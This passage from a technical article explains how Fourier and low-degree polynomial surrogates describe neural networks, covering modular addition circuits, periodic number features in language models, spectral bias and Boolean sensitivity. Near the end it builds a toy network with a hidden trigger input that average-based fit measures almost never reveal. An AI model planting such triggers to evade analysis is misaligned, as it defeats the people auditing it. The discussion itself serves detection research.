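and the corresponding sine. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights then turn this angle back by $w_kc$. Writing $s$ for $a+b$, the result is

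$$\cos(w_k(s-c)) = \cos(w_kc)\cos(w_ks) + \sin(w_kc)\sin(w_ks).$$

This step is linear because $\cos(w_kc)$ and $\sin(w_kc)$ are fixed weights. Summing over the five frequencies gives each candidate $c$ a score of about $\sum_k \alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, and the network outputs the candidate with the highest score.

A modulus of 7 is small enough to work out by hand. Let $a=3$ and $b=6$, so the right answer is 2:

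| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k=3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A cosine reaches 1 only after a whole number of turns. Because 7 is prime, $k(2-c)/7$ is a whole number only when $c=2$, so any one frequency ranks the right answer first. But the margin can be tiny. With modulus 113 and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a small error could reverse their order. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding frequencies widens the gap. If the network's five frequencies have equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja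 and colleagues (2025) prove in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

Nanda and colleagues fitted the five coefficients $\alpha_k$ by least squares, and the formula explained 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million scores. The good fit is partly due to the task, because any score that depends only on how far $c$ is from the right answer is a sum of such cosines, as the table's bottom row illustrates. But five of the 56 frequencies need not have been enough. If the variance were spread evenly, five would account for about 9% of it. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every frequency.

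### Removing frequencies and keeping only a few

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on these waves, since a close fit does not show that it does. They altered the network and measured its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
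| Replace the scores with the five-cosine formula | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the 10 matching directions in the MLP's activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those 10 directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The formula also performs slightly better than the network it approximates, so the 5% of variance it misses evidently did not help with the task. The linear surrogate for insurance costs, by contrast, did worse than its network. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes a similar test on small models that learned modular addition and subtraction in several synthetic languages. Five Fourier components of the MLP's activations, plus the mean, were enough to preserve the solution and were necessary for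 good performance.

Frequency tests can also show what happens during training. Nanda and colleagues' networks soon memorized their training examples but failed on new ones until about epoch 10,000, when their accuracy on these rose abruptly. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*. The researchers took copies of the network saved earlier in training and kept only the five frequencies that the final network uses. These tests showed that the general solution had begun to form after about 1,400 epochs. The abrupt rise came later, while the network was discarding what it had memorized.

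### Clock and pizza

The formula for the scores does not determine how the network computes $\cos(w_k(a+b))$. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms for this in networks that add modulo 59. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles of the two points by multiplying their coordinates, as in the identity above. Attention can perform this multiplication because the weight it gives to one input can depend on the other.

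The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the center at half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double that angle. It can do this without multiplying, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$ and ReLU units easily produce absolute values. The scores are then

$$\big|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints are at the center, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. In the example with modulus 7, the factor for $a=3$, $b=6$ and $k=1$ is 0.22, which shrinks the gap between the best two candidates from 0.38 to 0.08. The factor for $k=2$ is 0.90, so that frequency can compensate for the small gap at $k=1$.

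Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose constant attention weighted the inputs equally. They kept one circle of the constant-attention network's embedding at a time and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. The clock formula's 75% is a poor fit because the formulas overlap so much that if one were exactly right, the other would still explain about 80%.

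The constant-attention network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with only one circle and 91.4% with three. The ordinary transformer answered every question correctly with three. When the researchers gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks.

### The middle layer as numerical integration

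Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explain how in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). Nearly every neuron in their constant-attention networks works mainly at one frequency. If we write $w$ for $w_k$ and leave out the distance factor, a neuron with phase $\phi_i$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(w(a+b)/2+\phi_i)]$. Its output weight for candidate $c$ is proportional to $\cos(wc+2\phi_i)$, with an output phase almost exactly twice the input phase.

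The neurons' phases are spread around the circle, so adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(w(a+b)/2+\phi)\big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The doubling comes from the activation function. Applied to a cosine, ReLU produces a mixture of waves,

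$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \frac1\pi + \frac12\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos2\theta - \dots,$$

and the integral cancels all of them except $\cos2\theta$. The kink in ReLU, which rules out NN2Poly's Taylor expansion, is what makes this wave available.

Yip and colleagues measured the error in two ways for each of the main model's four frequencies:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
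| Actual error, from all inputs | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved upper bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average size of the integral. The researchers derived the bound from the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far the curve can be from the top of each rectangle. They added up these limits and a correction for phases that are not exactly doubled. The calculation takes one pass over the neurons and covers every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$ without running the network.

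A bound below 100% proves that the integral accounts for part of what the layer does. But the bounds are 10 to 16 times the actual errors, so most of the layer's accuracy remains unexplained. The neurons' phases are unevenly spaced, and the resulting errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to account for this cancellation. ReLU is the average of $x$ and $|x|$, and their bound covers only the absolute-value half. They treat the linear half separately. The bound also doesn't prove that the network always adds correctly, but a check of all 3,481 pairs shows that it does.

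Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. In those 100 networks, the actual errors were all below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

The same study found that the formula that best fits a network's outputs can point to the wrong algorithm. The networks had constant attention and should have been using the pizza algorithm, yet the clock formula fitted the main model's scores better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. When the researchers isolated the contribution of the absolute-value half, the pizza formula fitted better, by 0.99 to 0.85. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which favors the right answer most strongly when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, where the pizza algorithm fails. With this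 term added, the total resembles the clock algorithm's output, even though the network does not use that algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the inputs to the MLP, including in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the attention layer had already added the angles, the inputs for all pairs $(a,b)$ would lie on a circle. In both kinds of network they filled a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm. This is more direct evidence than a fit to the scores, but it concerns only the stage before the MLP. The networks still differed in their outputs, so the two groups may partly be disagreeing about what counts as a different algorithm. McCracken and colleagues treat clock and pizza as versions of one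 method, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and the frequencies together leave only one.

### Periodic features in language models

Language models trained on general text also represent numbers with periodic functions, even though ordinary addition does not wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the internal representation of a number $a$ with a linear term in $a$ plus sines and cosines of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and they call the resulting shape a helix.

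They tested the fit in GPT-J, one of the three models, by running the model on a sum with one number changed and then inserting a representation of the original number. Inserting the actual representation raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09, so for addition, waves describe the representation much better than powers of $a$ do. For dividing by 5 and rounding down, the helix and the polynomial each raised the score by 4.55, less than a generic statistical compression of the representation did.

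Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, because a helix for $a+b$ appears at the position where the models give their answer. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the helices for $a$ and $b$. Both the clock and the pizza algorithm would end with a representation of the sum, so the helix for $a+b$ does not show which one the models use.

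In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closer to that step in one of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating with period 12 around the circle on which it represents months. When the researchers copied the internal result of "6+8=" into another month question, the model tended to answer "February".

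The addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. They form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum modulo that period. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP lowered it to 86%, and most of the new errors were on large numbers. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to neighboring answers of the wrong parity. Many of the 28 also multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other when the question is about months, days or hours. How the model turns 14 into February remains unexplained, and other models may work differently.

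Periodic features can also be present without being useful. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger peak at period 10, but a linear classifier predicted the last digit from its embeddings no better than chance. With the transformer's embeddings, the classifier's accuracy was 85% of the way from chance to perfect.

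Fu and colleagues prove that peaks are necessary but not sufficient for such a classifier. For example, suppose the embedding of each number from 0 to 99 is the sum of its two digits. The tens digit contributes nothing at period 10 or its harmonics, so the peaks there are exactly those of the last digit. But 19 and 28 both have the embedding 10, so no classifier could tell from it which one ends in 9. Fu and colleagues say that Nanda and colleagues, among others, inferred too much from a spectrum. That criticism is fair for the peaks alone, but Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies and measured the effect.

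### Choosing a basis that suits the task

Fourier analysis suits modular addition because adding a fixed number moves every number the same distance around a circle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes Fourier transforms as "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they also suit modular multiplication if numbers are ordered by exponent instead of by size. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since $2=3^2$ and $6=3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding the exponents, which wrap around after six steps. When the analysis orders numbers this way, the trained network has only a few active frequencies, as in modular addition. Networks trained on multiplication appear to use all frequencies when numbers are ordered by size, which the paper attributes to the wrong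 choice of basis.

The analyst had to know this structure in advance, which is harder for less familiar tasks. McCracken and colleagues recount that researchers extended the Fourier account to networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a list). Others later found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions.

Even on modular addition, many networks are less regular than the published examples. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of accurate one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. A network can fail this test by mixing several frequencies in one direction, so failing does not rule out a Fourier description. But some embeddings formed a line, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain those networks.

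Fu and colleagues tested whether wrapping around matters by training transformers only on addition. In one version, the model read and wrote long numbers in blocks of three digits. Each block of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry, and the networks reliably developed usable features with periods 2, 5 and 10. In the other version, every number and sum fitted into a single block, so nothing wrapped around. The frequencies then varied with the training method and the random seed, and the classifiers stayed near chance.

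The features also depended on the number base. Training in base 15 produced features for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. Training in base 16 produced peaks at arbitrary frequencies and no usable features, perhaps because 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of smaller coprime numbers. Language models can learn periodic features from ordinary text as well as from arithmetic tasks that wrap around.

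### Filters in a fluid-flow network

Fourier analysis suits convolutional networks because a convolution applies the same small table of weights, the *kernel*, at every position of its input. A convolution therefore preserves a wave's frequency, though it may change the wave's height and shift it. The kernel's Fourier transform gives how much it amplifies or weakens each frequency. For example, the one-dimensional kernel $(\frac14,\frac12,\frac14)$ multiplies a wave that advances by an angle $\omega$ per step by $(1+\cos\omega)/2$. It leaves constants unchanged and removes the fastest wave, which flips sign at every step, so it is a *low-pass filter*. With minus signs on the outer weights, the factor becomes $(1-\cos\omega)/2$ and the kernel is a *high-pass filter*.

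In 2023 Adam Subel and colleagues at Rice University applied this analysis to a network that predicts how turbulent flows of air or water change. The network has about a million parameters, grouped into about 40,000 five-by-five kernels. Rice University's *Scientific AI's 'black box' is no match for 200-year-old method* reports that the kernels' Fourier transforms showed a combination of low-pass filters, high-pass filters and Gabor filters, which respond to waves of a particular frequency and direction within a small patch. After the researchers retrained the network for a different task, more than 99% of the kernels were still similar to the originals.

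Physicists know these filters well, so the finding connects the weights to familiar operations. It explains less than the analysis of modular addition does, because a list of filters does not show how the network combines them, and the activation functions between layers mix frequencies. A kernel with only 25 weights separates frequencies coarsely, so some untrained kernels might resemble the same filters. Running the analysis on random kernels would show how much of the resemblance comes from training.

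## Degree and frequency as measures of what was learned

Low-degree surrogates fit many trained networks well, possibly because networks tend to learn simple functions. If so, a good low-degree fit might be evidence that a particular network is simple. Judging this requires a measure of simplicity, such as the average degree of the network's polynomial expansion or the average frequency of its Fourier expansion.

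### Two averages that can disagree

Suppose a function is a sum of building blocks with coefficients $c_k$, where $k$ is the degree of a polynomial or the number of cycles in a wave. The average of $k$, weighted by coefficient size, is

$$\frac{\sum_k |c_k|\,k}{\sum_k |c_k|}.$$

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compute it with sines and cosines to get an average frequency, and with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard orthogonal family, to get an average degree. The two averages rank even very simple functions differently. On the interval from −1 to 1:

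| Function | Average degree | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 3.4 |
| $\sin \pi x$ | 2.3 | 1 |

The sine is a single wave, but no finite polynomial equals it. The line has degree 1, but a Fourier series repeats the interval endlessly, turning the line into a sawtooth with a jump at every repeat. The sawtooth's coefficients shrink only as $1/k$, so the line's average frequency, weighted by coefficient size, rises from 3.4 for waves of up to 10 cycles to 19 for waves of up to 100.

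The average frequency also depends on how the coefficients are weighted. Squaring them lowers the line's average from 3.4 to 1.9, because small coefficients then count for less. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) shows that the average squared gradient gives high frequencies more weight, multiplying the power at each frequency by the frequency squared. Some explanation methods average squared gradients over noisy copies of an input, which suppresses the highest frequencies. The amount of noise therefore determines which band of frequencies the explanation reflects, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that two noise levels can give contradictory explanations.

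Both averages also depend on the coordinates used to describe the input. In the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ completes up to 52 cycles as $a$ runs through its possible values, but the same function is a polynomial of degree 2 in the embedding's sines and cosines.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that researchers use several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. In practice, these often agree. For example, average frequency, average degree and compressibility were closely correlated across Teney and colleagues' random networks.

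### Networks learn low frequencies first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5. They recorded each network's Fourier transform every 100 steps. The networks fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. As they added more random noise to the trained weights, the high-frequency waves deteriorated much sooner than the low-frequency ones.

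Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, reproduced the order of learning using only the networks' predictions. They fitted a Gaussian process to the outputs of 20 such networks at several stages of training, and the range of frequencies in the fitted process widened as training continued.

A simplified model of training explains this order. For very wide networks, the error splits into independent components, and component $i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda_i t}$, where $t$ is training time. Each $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the *neural tangent kernel*, a matrix that describes how training on one example changes the output on another. If a fast wave's eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than a slow wave's, the fast wave takes 100 times longer to learn. The fraction of a wave learned by time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda_i t}$, which does not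 depend on the wave's height and so agrees with Rahaman and colleagues' result.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that lower-degree spherical harmonics are easier to learn when inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere. Spherical harmonics are the building blocks in this setting, and they have a degree as well as a frequency. The review *Spectral methods* (2026) describes the kernel explanation as valid in certain situations.

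Networks can eventually learn high frequencies that they are slow to fit at first. In *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a network did so when the loss gave more weight to its high-frequency outputs. The shape of the data also affects how easily a network learns high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and defined the target waves along the curve. The network learned high-frequency waves more easily when the flower had more petals, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a winding curve.

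More accurate networks do not always learn lower-frequency functions. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found a spectral bias in image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, changes that improved accuracy tended to raise the learned function's overall frequency while lowering it near examples of each class. A single average over all inputs would not show this difference.

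### Simplicity before training

To measure how much of the simplicity comes from the architecture alone, Teney and colleagues drew random weights, evaluated each untrained network on a grid of two-dimensional inputs and computed the averages above. Nearly all ReLU networks were simple, whatever their depth and weight scale. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply as the weights or the depth increased. The number of units per layer made no difference. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, and multiplying activations together raised it.

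ReLU tolerates large weights because multiplying a unit's weights and bias by 10 makes its output 10 times larger without changing its shape. The same change turns a tanh unit from a gentle slope into something close to a step. This may reconcile the result with *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), which describes spectral bias as weaker with ReLU because of its kinks. A tanh network with small weights is nearly linear and can be smoother than a ReLU network, but this does not hold when its weights are large.

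The starting bias carries over into training. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several integers from 0 to 15, take the remainder modulo 10, 7 or 4, and report whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. A smaller modulus makes the answer alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks fit the training examples in all three versions but generalized only with modulus 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalized on all three after the researchers tuned the scale of the activations.

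Teney and Jiang (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to search for better activation functions. On images, the best ones were nearly identical to ReLU and GELU. On tabular data, regression and algorithmic tasks, activations that favored more complex functions did better. A network's preference for simplicity thus depends on choices developers made, probably because those choices worked well on images.

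Gradient descent evidently adds its own bias to that of the architecture. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. They estimated the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that classify the training images perfectly, and compared it with the accuracy gradient descent reached. With 30 MNIST images and their basic architecture, the most common accuracy was 28.5%, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the accuracies were 75.0% and 88.5%. The advantage of gradient descent shrank with more data in most of their comparisons, perhaps partly because more training data leaves less for any bias to determine.

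Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measured degree in trained networks. To avoid the huge number of terms in a multivariate polynomial, they fitted a one-variable Chebyshev polynomial to the network's output along each of many straight lines between pairs of data points. Their *effective degree* is the sum $\sum_k|c_k|k$, where $c_k$ is the coefficient of the degree-$k$ Chebyshev polynomial, with or without division by $\sum_k|c_k|$, averaged over the lines. On CIFAR-10 it predicted the gap between training and test accuracy better than weight size or the sharpness of the minimum did. On modular division, a grokking task, it rose while the network memorized, peaked near the point where the network began to generalize, and then fell.

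Penalizing effective degree during training raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed effective degree directly. They also report that the penalty can fail when a simple feature is easy to exploit but unreliable.

### Transformers and functions that depend on every bit

For yes-or-no inputs there is a third way to describe average degree. The *sensitivity* of a function at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped. If the outputs are 1 and −1, the average sensitivity over all inputs equals

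$$\sum_T F(T)^2\,|T|,$$

the average degree weighted by squared Boolean Fourier coefficients. The majority vote of three bits, for example, equals $\frac12(x_1+x_2+x_3) - \frac12x_1x_2x_3$ when the bits are 1 and −1. Its average degree is $3\cdot\frac14\cdot1+\frac14\cdot3=1.5$. Counting flips gives the same number, since two of the eight inputs are unanimous and have sensitivity 0, and the other six have sensitivity 2.

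*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) uses average sensitivity to explain why transformers struggle with parity, where flipping any bit of any input changes the output. Attention averages over positions, so one bit among $n$ usually shifts the average by only about $1/n$. Layer normalization can magnify this small difference by dividing by a tiny standard deviation. But the paper proves that if the network is wide enough for its depth, even tiny random changes to the weights of a transformer that computes parity cause a large error on sufficiently long inputs. By the identity above, other functions with much of their variance at degrees proportional to $n$ are fragile too. The fast waves in Rahaman and colleagues' networks were fragile in a similar way.

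Their experiments agree with the theorem. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much the output changed when they randomly perturbed the weights. For parity, the effect grew steadily with input length. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. Transformers trained on part of a random function of 10 bits also filled in the rest in a way that made the whole function less sensitive than the true one.

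*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that does compute parity, with ordinary softmax attention and no layer normalization. It also proves that a single layer cannot, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows little faster than $\sqrt n$. For transformers with more than one layer, the difficulty with parity therefore lies in learning it.

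Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, showed that average sensitivity is not the right quantity for predicting that difficulty:

| Function of $n$ bits | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | $n$ | none |
| First bit | 1 | none |
| Majority | proportional to $\sqrt n$ | most |

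They proved that, once inputs are long enough, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely has many inputs at which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. This rules out parity and the first-bit function, even though the latter has low average sensitivity, but not majority, which their transformers learned reliably.

The result about the first bit is compatible with the experiments Hahn and Rofin cite, in which transformers learn it well, because the theorem requires one set of weights to answer with a fixed margin at every length, and the experiments used limited lengths. The theorem also assumes layer normalization without the small number that software normally adds to the denominator. Kövér and colleagues show that with this number included, no transformer can meet the requirement for any non-constant function. So these limits apply to very long inputs and have little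 bearing on a sentence of twenty words.

Transformers learn parity when they can output intermediate results. If the network outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that with these intermediate steps, the fragility stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

### Staircase functions

Intermediate steps can also be part of the function itself. Take bits equal to 1 or −1 and compare

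$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 \qquad\text{with}\qquad z_1z_2z_3,$$

where the three relevant bits are hidden among 100. Both functions have degree 3. In the sum, $z_1$ alone correlates with the output, so gradient descent can find it. Once a hidden unit responds to $z_1$, a small weight on $z_2$ improves the fit because of the term $z_1z_2$, and $z_3$ follows in the same way. Each step searches about 100 candidates. The bare product, a parity of three bits, has no correlation with any single bit or pair. The gradient initially contains almost no information about which of the 161,700 possible triples matters.

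The sum is a *staircase function*, in which each higher-order term adds one new input. The *leap* is the largest number of new inputs that any step must add at once, which is 1 for the sum and 3 for the product. According to *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), gradient methods on suitable networks need on the order of $d^{\,l-1}$ examples for certain functions of $d$ inputs with leap $l$. With 100 inputs, going from leap 2 to leap 3 multiplies that estimate by 100.

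Leaps also exist for normally distributed inputs, where they are measured by Hermite degree instead of the number of new bits. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyzes a network that learns to imitate a sum of two ReLU units. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the degree-1 part is $\frac12(x_1+x_2)$, so the network first finds the direction midway between the two units. The difference $x_1-x_2$ first appears at degree 2, as a square, and the network learns to tell the units apart later.

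A high degree therefore doesn't by itself make a function hard to learn. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends staircases to functions with high-degree terms, provided that each term builds on a few earlier ones. However, a hierarchy alone doesn't make a function easy to learn. In *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, Li and Mossel (2025) studied functions arranged as trees. If every function in the tree is far enough from linear, a little noise in the inputs makes the output almost unpredictable as the tree gets deeper, and they derive lower bounds on learning from this. A staircase is easier to learn because its low-order terms are detectable in the output. If networks learn interactions by building on lower-order ones, we would expect the hierarchy that ProxySPEX relies on, though other explanations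 are possible.

### From a low-degree fit to a simple network

The evidence indicates that common architectures, trained in the usual way, tend to learn functions whose variance lies mostly at low degrees and frequencies. They also learn higher-order terms more easily when lower-order terms lead up to them. An analyst can reasonably expect a low-degree surrogate to fit such a network, but it is less safe to infer from a good fit that the network is simple.

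One difficulty is that the quality of a fit depends on the input distribution. Under normal inputs with mean 0, the best straight line explains 99.9% of the variance of $\sin x$ if the standard deviation is 0.3, 85% if it is 1, and 0.2% if it is 3. So when a line explains 99.9% of the variance, the function may be simple, or the inputs may cover only a small part of it. The architecture alone can also produce a good fit, which makes the MNIST training curves discussed earlier harder to interpret.

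The other difficulty is that $R^2$, average degree and average sensitivity are all averages, and an average hardly registers rare events. Consider a network with 20 inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1:

$$f(x) = x_1 - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{20}-19).$$

The ReLU unit outputs 1 when all 20 input variables are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network therefore returns $x_1$ on all but one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible inputs. On that input, it returns −9 instead of 1.

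The surrogate $g(x)=x_1$ has a mean squared error of $100/2^{20}\approx0.0001$, against a variance of about 1, so its $R^2$ is 99.99%. The error on the exceptional input would have to be about 235 instead of 10 to lower $R^2$ to 95%. An analyst who makes 10,000 random queries has a 1% chance of finding the exception, and needs about three million queries for a 95% chance.

The network's exact polynomial has degree 20, but the exception changes each of the $2^{20}$ Boolean Fourier coefficients by only 0.00001, so a sparse surrogate would drop all of them except the coefficient of $x_1$. The average degree is 1.001 when weighted by squared coefficients. It is 9.2 when weighted by absolute values, because the absolute values of the million tiny coefficients add up to 10, while the coefficient of $x_1$ is 1. The absolute-value average would therefore reveal the exception, but calculating it requires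 accurate values for all million coefficients.

Zhang and colleagues weight degrees by coefficient size so that negligible high-order terms do not dominate the measure. This makes sense for predicting average accuracy, but here those negligible terms represent the entire exception. Their lines between random data points would also almost never pass close enough to the exceptional input for it to affect the measure.

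A preference for simple functions does not rule out such a network, because the network is simple by most of these measures and needs only one extra ReLU unit. Ordinary training would be unlikely to create that unit if the exceptional input never appeared in the data, but someone could deliberately add it as a hidden trigger, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did with their black diamond.

Changing the input distribution can reveal the exception. If each input is 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, all 20 inputs are 1 about 12% of the time, and the $R^2$ of the same surrogate falls from 0.9999 to −0.15. But an analyst who doesn't suspect a trigger has no particular reason to choose that distribution, and a trigger that mixed 1s and −1s would require a different one.

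## Roots, decision boundaries and solving for inputs

An analyst can also fix a formula's output and solve for the inputs that produce it (the *preimage* of that output). This is hard with a network and often easy with a low-degree polynomial. The analyst may want to know where the output is zero, or which words to remove from a text to change the output most. With a classifier, the analyst usually wants the nearest input that changes the decision. A surrogate gives an answer in each case, but that answer may be false for the network.

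### Solving the ReLU quadratic

The best quadratic for a ReLU unit with standard normal input, $0.199+0.5x+0.199x^2$, has an $R^2$ of 96.7%. Finding where it equals a target $t$ is the same as finding the roots of the quadratic minus $t$, so the school formula covers every target:

| Target output | Solutions of the quadratic | ReLU at those inputs | True solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 and −3.62 | 1.11 and 0 | 1 |
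| 0 | −0.50 and −2.01 | 0 and 0 | every $x \le 0$ |
| −0.1 | −0.99 and −1.52 | 0 and 0 | none |

For target 1, one of the quadratic's solutions is close to the true input and the other is false. For target 0, both solutions are correct, but so is every other point on a half-line. For target −0.1, the quadratic has two solutions, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

An error in the surrogate moves a solution by roughly the error divided by the slope. At $x=1$ the quadratic is 0.10 too low and its slope is 0.90, so the solution moves by about 0.11. Where the network is flat, even a tiny error can create or remove solutions.

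Raising the degree doesn't necessarily help. The fourth-degree surrogate has a higher $R^2$, 98.6%, but has four roots, at about −2.99, −1.56, −0.39 and 4.9. At the last root, where the surrogate is 0, the unit returns 4.9.

The analyst therefore has to check each candidate solution on the network, which takes one query. Some candidates can also be corrected by applying Newton's method to the network. At 1.11 the unit's output is 0.11 too high and its slope is 1, so a single Newton step lands exactly on 1. At −3.62 the output and slope are both 0, so Newton's method cannot take a step and the analyst can only discard the candidate. Checking candidates does not reveal solutions that the surrogate lacks. A quadratic has at most two roots, so if a network crosses zero five times, its quadratic surrogate misses at least three of the crossings.

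### The nearest point on a decision boundary

With $n$ inputs, the solutions of one equation usually form a surface of $n-1$ dimensions. Fixing all ten scores of a digit classifier with 784 pixels would typically leave a 774-dimensional set of solutions, so the scores don't determine a unique input. Asking for the solution nearest to a given input does, unless several are equally near.

A classifier's decision changes where its two highest scores are equal. If the scores are polynomials, the boundary between classes $c$ and $c'$ lies on the surface $f_c(x)-f_{c'}(x)=0$. The *robustness margin* of an input $u$ is its distance to the nearest boundary, and a change to $u$ smaller than this margin cannot alter the decision.

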